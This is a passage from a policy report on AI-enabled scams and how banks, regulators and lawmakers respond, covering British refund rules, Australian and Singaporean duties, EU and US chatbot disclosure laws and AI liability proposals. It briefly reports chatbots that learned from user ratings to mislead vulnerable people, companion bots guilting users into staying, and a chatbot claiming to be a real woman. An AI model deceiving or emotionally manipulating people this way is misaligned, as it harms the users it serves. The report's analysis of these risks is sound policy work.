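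A 40-minute call takes about 5% of a 14-hour shift in a scam compound, but an automated scammer loses almost nothing, so collecting account details should stay useful for longer than wasting scammers' time. Neither company's figures show how many people its decoys have saved from being scammed.

### Slowing and checking payments

Even a persuasive scammer needs the victim to send the money. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the customer time to calm down and ask someone else. It helps less against romance-baiting, because the scammer has had months to prepare the victim and may coach them on what to tell the bank.

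American brokers must ask customers to name a trusted contact, whom the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. The contact gets no control over the account. A trusted contact can offer a second opinion without the victim having to ask for it, but only if the customer has named one, and that person could be unreachable or be the exploiter. Brokers may also temporarily hold withdrawals by customers aged 65 and over when they suspect fraud.

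Confirmation of payee compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. British banks introduced it in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. It catches a scammer who claims to be the tax office but gives the details of a private account. It doesn't help when the scammer gives the real name of the money mule who holds the account, or when victims move money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name.

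Cryptocurrency machines let people turn cash into cryptocurrency in minutes. The FBI received nearly 11,000 complaints involving them in 2024, with losses of about $247 million. California limits each customer to $1,000 a day with any one operator. At that limit, a victim would need more than three weeks to pay the average loss in those complaints, about $22,500, but could pay it faster by using several operators. Australia limits cash transactions at the machines to A$5,000. Such limits could reduce losses at the machines while victims pay in other ways, so total fraud losses are a better measure of whether the limits work.

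### Britain's refunds

American banks generally have to refund a transfer that a thief made, but not one that a deceived customer made. Since October 2024 Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund both kinds. A customer tricked into paying another UK account can recover up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so the receiving firm has a reason to look for mule accounts among its customers. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, unless those customers were vulnerable.

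In the first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). That share excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compared refunds with nearly all reported losses from authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim makes the payment. It found that the share refunded had risen from 54% to 65%. Individual firms' rates ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they recorded cases differently.

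The value of these scams also fell. In the first year of the policy, it was about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Their total refund bill did not change, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses.

The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Its main evidence that the policy caused the fall is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, but that alone is unlikely to explain falls of this size. Firms also told the evaluators that they had strengthened their controls because they might have to pay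 refunds.

Some of the fraud may have shifted to payments sent abroad, which the rules don't cover. Losses on those scam payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the policy had caused that entire increase, the net fall in fraud would be £34 million a year, less than the firms' added costs. That assumption is pessimistic, since losses abroad might have risen anyway. The £73 million figure would also understate the benefit if fraud within Britain might otherwise have kept growing.

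There is no evidence yet that the policy works against long scams. The evaluation covered scams from the first 12 months, but victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, according to a claims company's data cited by Frontier Economics. Customers must report a payment within 13 months to qualify, so many could miss the deadline. The rules also usually exclude payments to a cryptocurrency exchange, a common route for the money in romance-baiting.

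### Whether refunds make people careless

Critics of mandatory refunds argue that people who expect their bank to cover a loss will check less carefully before they pay, and that some will report scams that never happened to claim money. Honest customers would then face higher charges and slower payments.

Neither kind of abuse is visible in the British figures so far. In the first 18 months, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and that share was lowest in the last two quarters. They rejected only 0.2% as invented.

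Rejected claims are a weak measure of customer carelessness, though. Firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been reckless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none. A few firms suspected that false claims had increased but could not prove it.

A better reason to doubt the objection is that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and people can't become careless because of a protection they haven't heard of. It also means that nobody has yet tested how a well-informed public would behave. People still have reasons to be careful, since a refund doesn't undo the shame or the loss of a supposed partner. The PSR plans to consult formally on changes in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

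### Duties on telephone companies and platforms

The British rules make payment firms bear the cost of scams, although a scam usually begins on a social network or by telephone. According to *AI Scams Threaten Seniors*, a banking representative argued at the Senate hearing in July 2026 that technology and telephone companies must share responsibility because the best prevention is to stop criminals from reaching people. Australia and Singapore have gone further than Britain in making these companies share responsibility, but they give victims a weaker right to a refund.

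| Country | Firms with duties | When a victim can recover money | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Banks and other payment firms | In most eligible cases, even if the firms did nothing wrong | Excludes payments abroad and most payments to cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Australia | Banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, once the government designates them | When a firm broke its duties | A firm that met its duties owes nothing |
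| Singapore | Banks and telephone companies | When a firm broke a listed duty | Covers phishing in which a thief uses stolen login details, not payments victims make themselves |

Australia's law, passed in February 2025, requires firms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The detailed duties depend on codes for each industry. Singapore's framework, in force since December 2024, requires the bank to pay the whole loss if it failed in a duty such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to block a fraudulent text message, the telephone company pays.

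These approaches reward firms for following the rules, whereas the British one rewards them for reducing fraud by any means. However, the Australian law can apply to platforms that sell advertisements to scammers, which the British refund rules do not cover. Australia's reported losses fell by about a quarter in 2024, before its law existed, so the law could not have caused that drop.

### Laws against AI deception

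Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

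The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies whether a system is meant to distort people's behaviour or merely has that effect. It could therefore cover a chatbot that learned from user ratings to mislead susceptible people, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, even without proof that the company intended this. But the Act's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, so it is unclear whether loneliness or bereavement would count. A chatbot that delays a goodbye by a minute or two would probably not meet the threshold of significant harm.

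The EU AI Act's disclosure duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally label it. Developers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, though EU negotiators agreed to give products already on the market a few extra months to comply.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under existing telephone law, so callers generally need consent before using one in automated calls. The US-based political consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire had publicly admitted his role, and the FCC fined him $6 million. A US-based telephone company that had carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

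A scammer in a guarded compound abroad is much harder to punish than a legitimate company. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, the FTC concedes that civil law won't always deter someone already willing to commit crimes, and that gathering evidence and enforcing judgments abroad is difficult and expensive. A duty to disclose AI adds little to the penalties scammers already face for fraud, and obeying it would ruin the scam. Legitimate companies comply because they can be found and have a reputation and customers to lose.

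Disclosure rules can still hinder criminals through the companies whose services they use. The FTC now prioritizes cases against American firms that unlawfully help foreign scammers. It reached a $5 million settlement with the payment processor Paddle, which had allegedly given tech-support scammers access to the US card system. A disclosure duty could also make it easier to prove a case against a business like the studio that used AI to run fake dating profiles. Investigators would only have to show that users were talking to undisclosed bots, not that the owners intended fraud.

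### What disclosure does for companion chatbots

Disclosure laws have more force over makers of companion chatbots, because most are identifiable companies. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires a companion chatbot to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's, in effect since January 2026, requires this notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Both states also require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

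These rules address cases like that of Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a chatbot that claimed to be a real woman. But his chat already carried such a notice, so a rule against chatbots claiming to be human would have fitted his case better.

Disclosure does much less to protect people from emotional pressure. Participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to AI and still became sadder about parting from the warm versions. People who feel guilty about leaving a chatbot usually know it is AI, so a law against guilt-inducing goodbyes has to restrict the tactic itself. An early version of California's bill would have limited reward features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed this before it passed. Washington state passed a law in 2026, due to take effect in January 2027, that restricts manipulative techniques for prolonging a minor's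 emotional relationship with a chatbot. Adults will have less protection, partly because it is hard to write a rule that forbids chatbots from acting needy but still lets adults enjoy melodramatic characters.

### Bills before Congress

At the July hearing, senators promoted bills to create a national anti-scam strategy and a central place to report fraud, improve police training, and study how AI affects older people. The bills would mainly improve the government's own response. A single reporting system could also produce better figures than the overlapping databases of the FBI and FTC.

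Other bills introduced since 2025 would regulate AI or its misuse more directly. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI, which might deter offenders in the United States but would do little to deter those its courts cannot reach. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. Critics object that checking ages means collecting identity documents or similar data from adults too. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

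### Making AI companies pay or report

The AI LEAD Act, another of these bills, would let people sue AI developers for harm caused by defective products. Supporters argue that companies will invest more in safety if they bear the cost of failures. The British refund rules give this argument some support, since payment firms did more to prevent fraud once they had to reimburse victims.

But a bank can see a suspicious payment and stop it, while an AI company may see only a request to translate "good morning". Even if the company could have known more, a court would struggle to decide how much of the loss the model caused. Strict liability could lead companies to refuse harmless requests or read far more of users' private conversations. It could also push scammers towards open-weight models.

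The case for holding a company liable is stronger when its own chatbot causes the harm, which is what lawsuits over companion apps allege. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. They do not cover purely financial losses, so they could help someone harmed by a companion chatbot but not someone who only lost savings to a scam.

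A narrower rule would make a company liable only if it ignored a warning. EU negotiators agreed on a similar rule for online platforms in November 2025. A platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would have to compensate banks that refund the victims. Under such a rule, an AI company would have to act on credible reports about an account but would not have to judge every translation.

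Heiding and Lermen suggest that the law require AI companies to monitor for misuse. Such a law could also require them to report what they find, so that a bank or another AI company could act on the same evidence. California already requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but that law covers catastrophic risks, not ordinary fraud.

Mandatory reporting can encourage companies to report too much. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up, partly because firms risk punishment mainly for reporting too little. AI companies would have the same incentive, and their reports would contain more intimate material. An automatic rule could also flag innocent people, since someone who pastes in a suspicious message to check it sends the company much the same text as the criminal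 who wrote it. Limiting mandatory reports to accounts that human investigators have already closed for fraud would avoid most of these mistakes but would miss scammers the company hadn't noticed.
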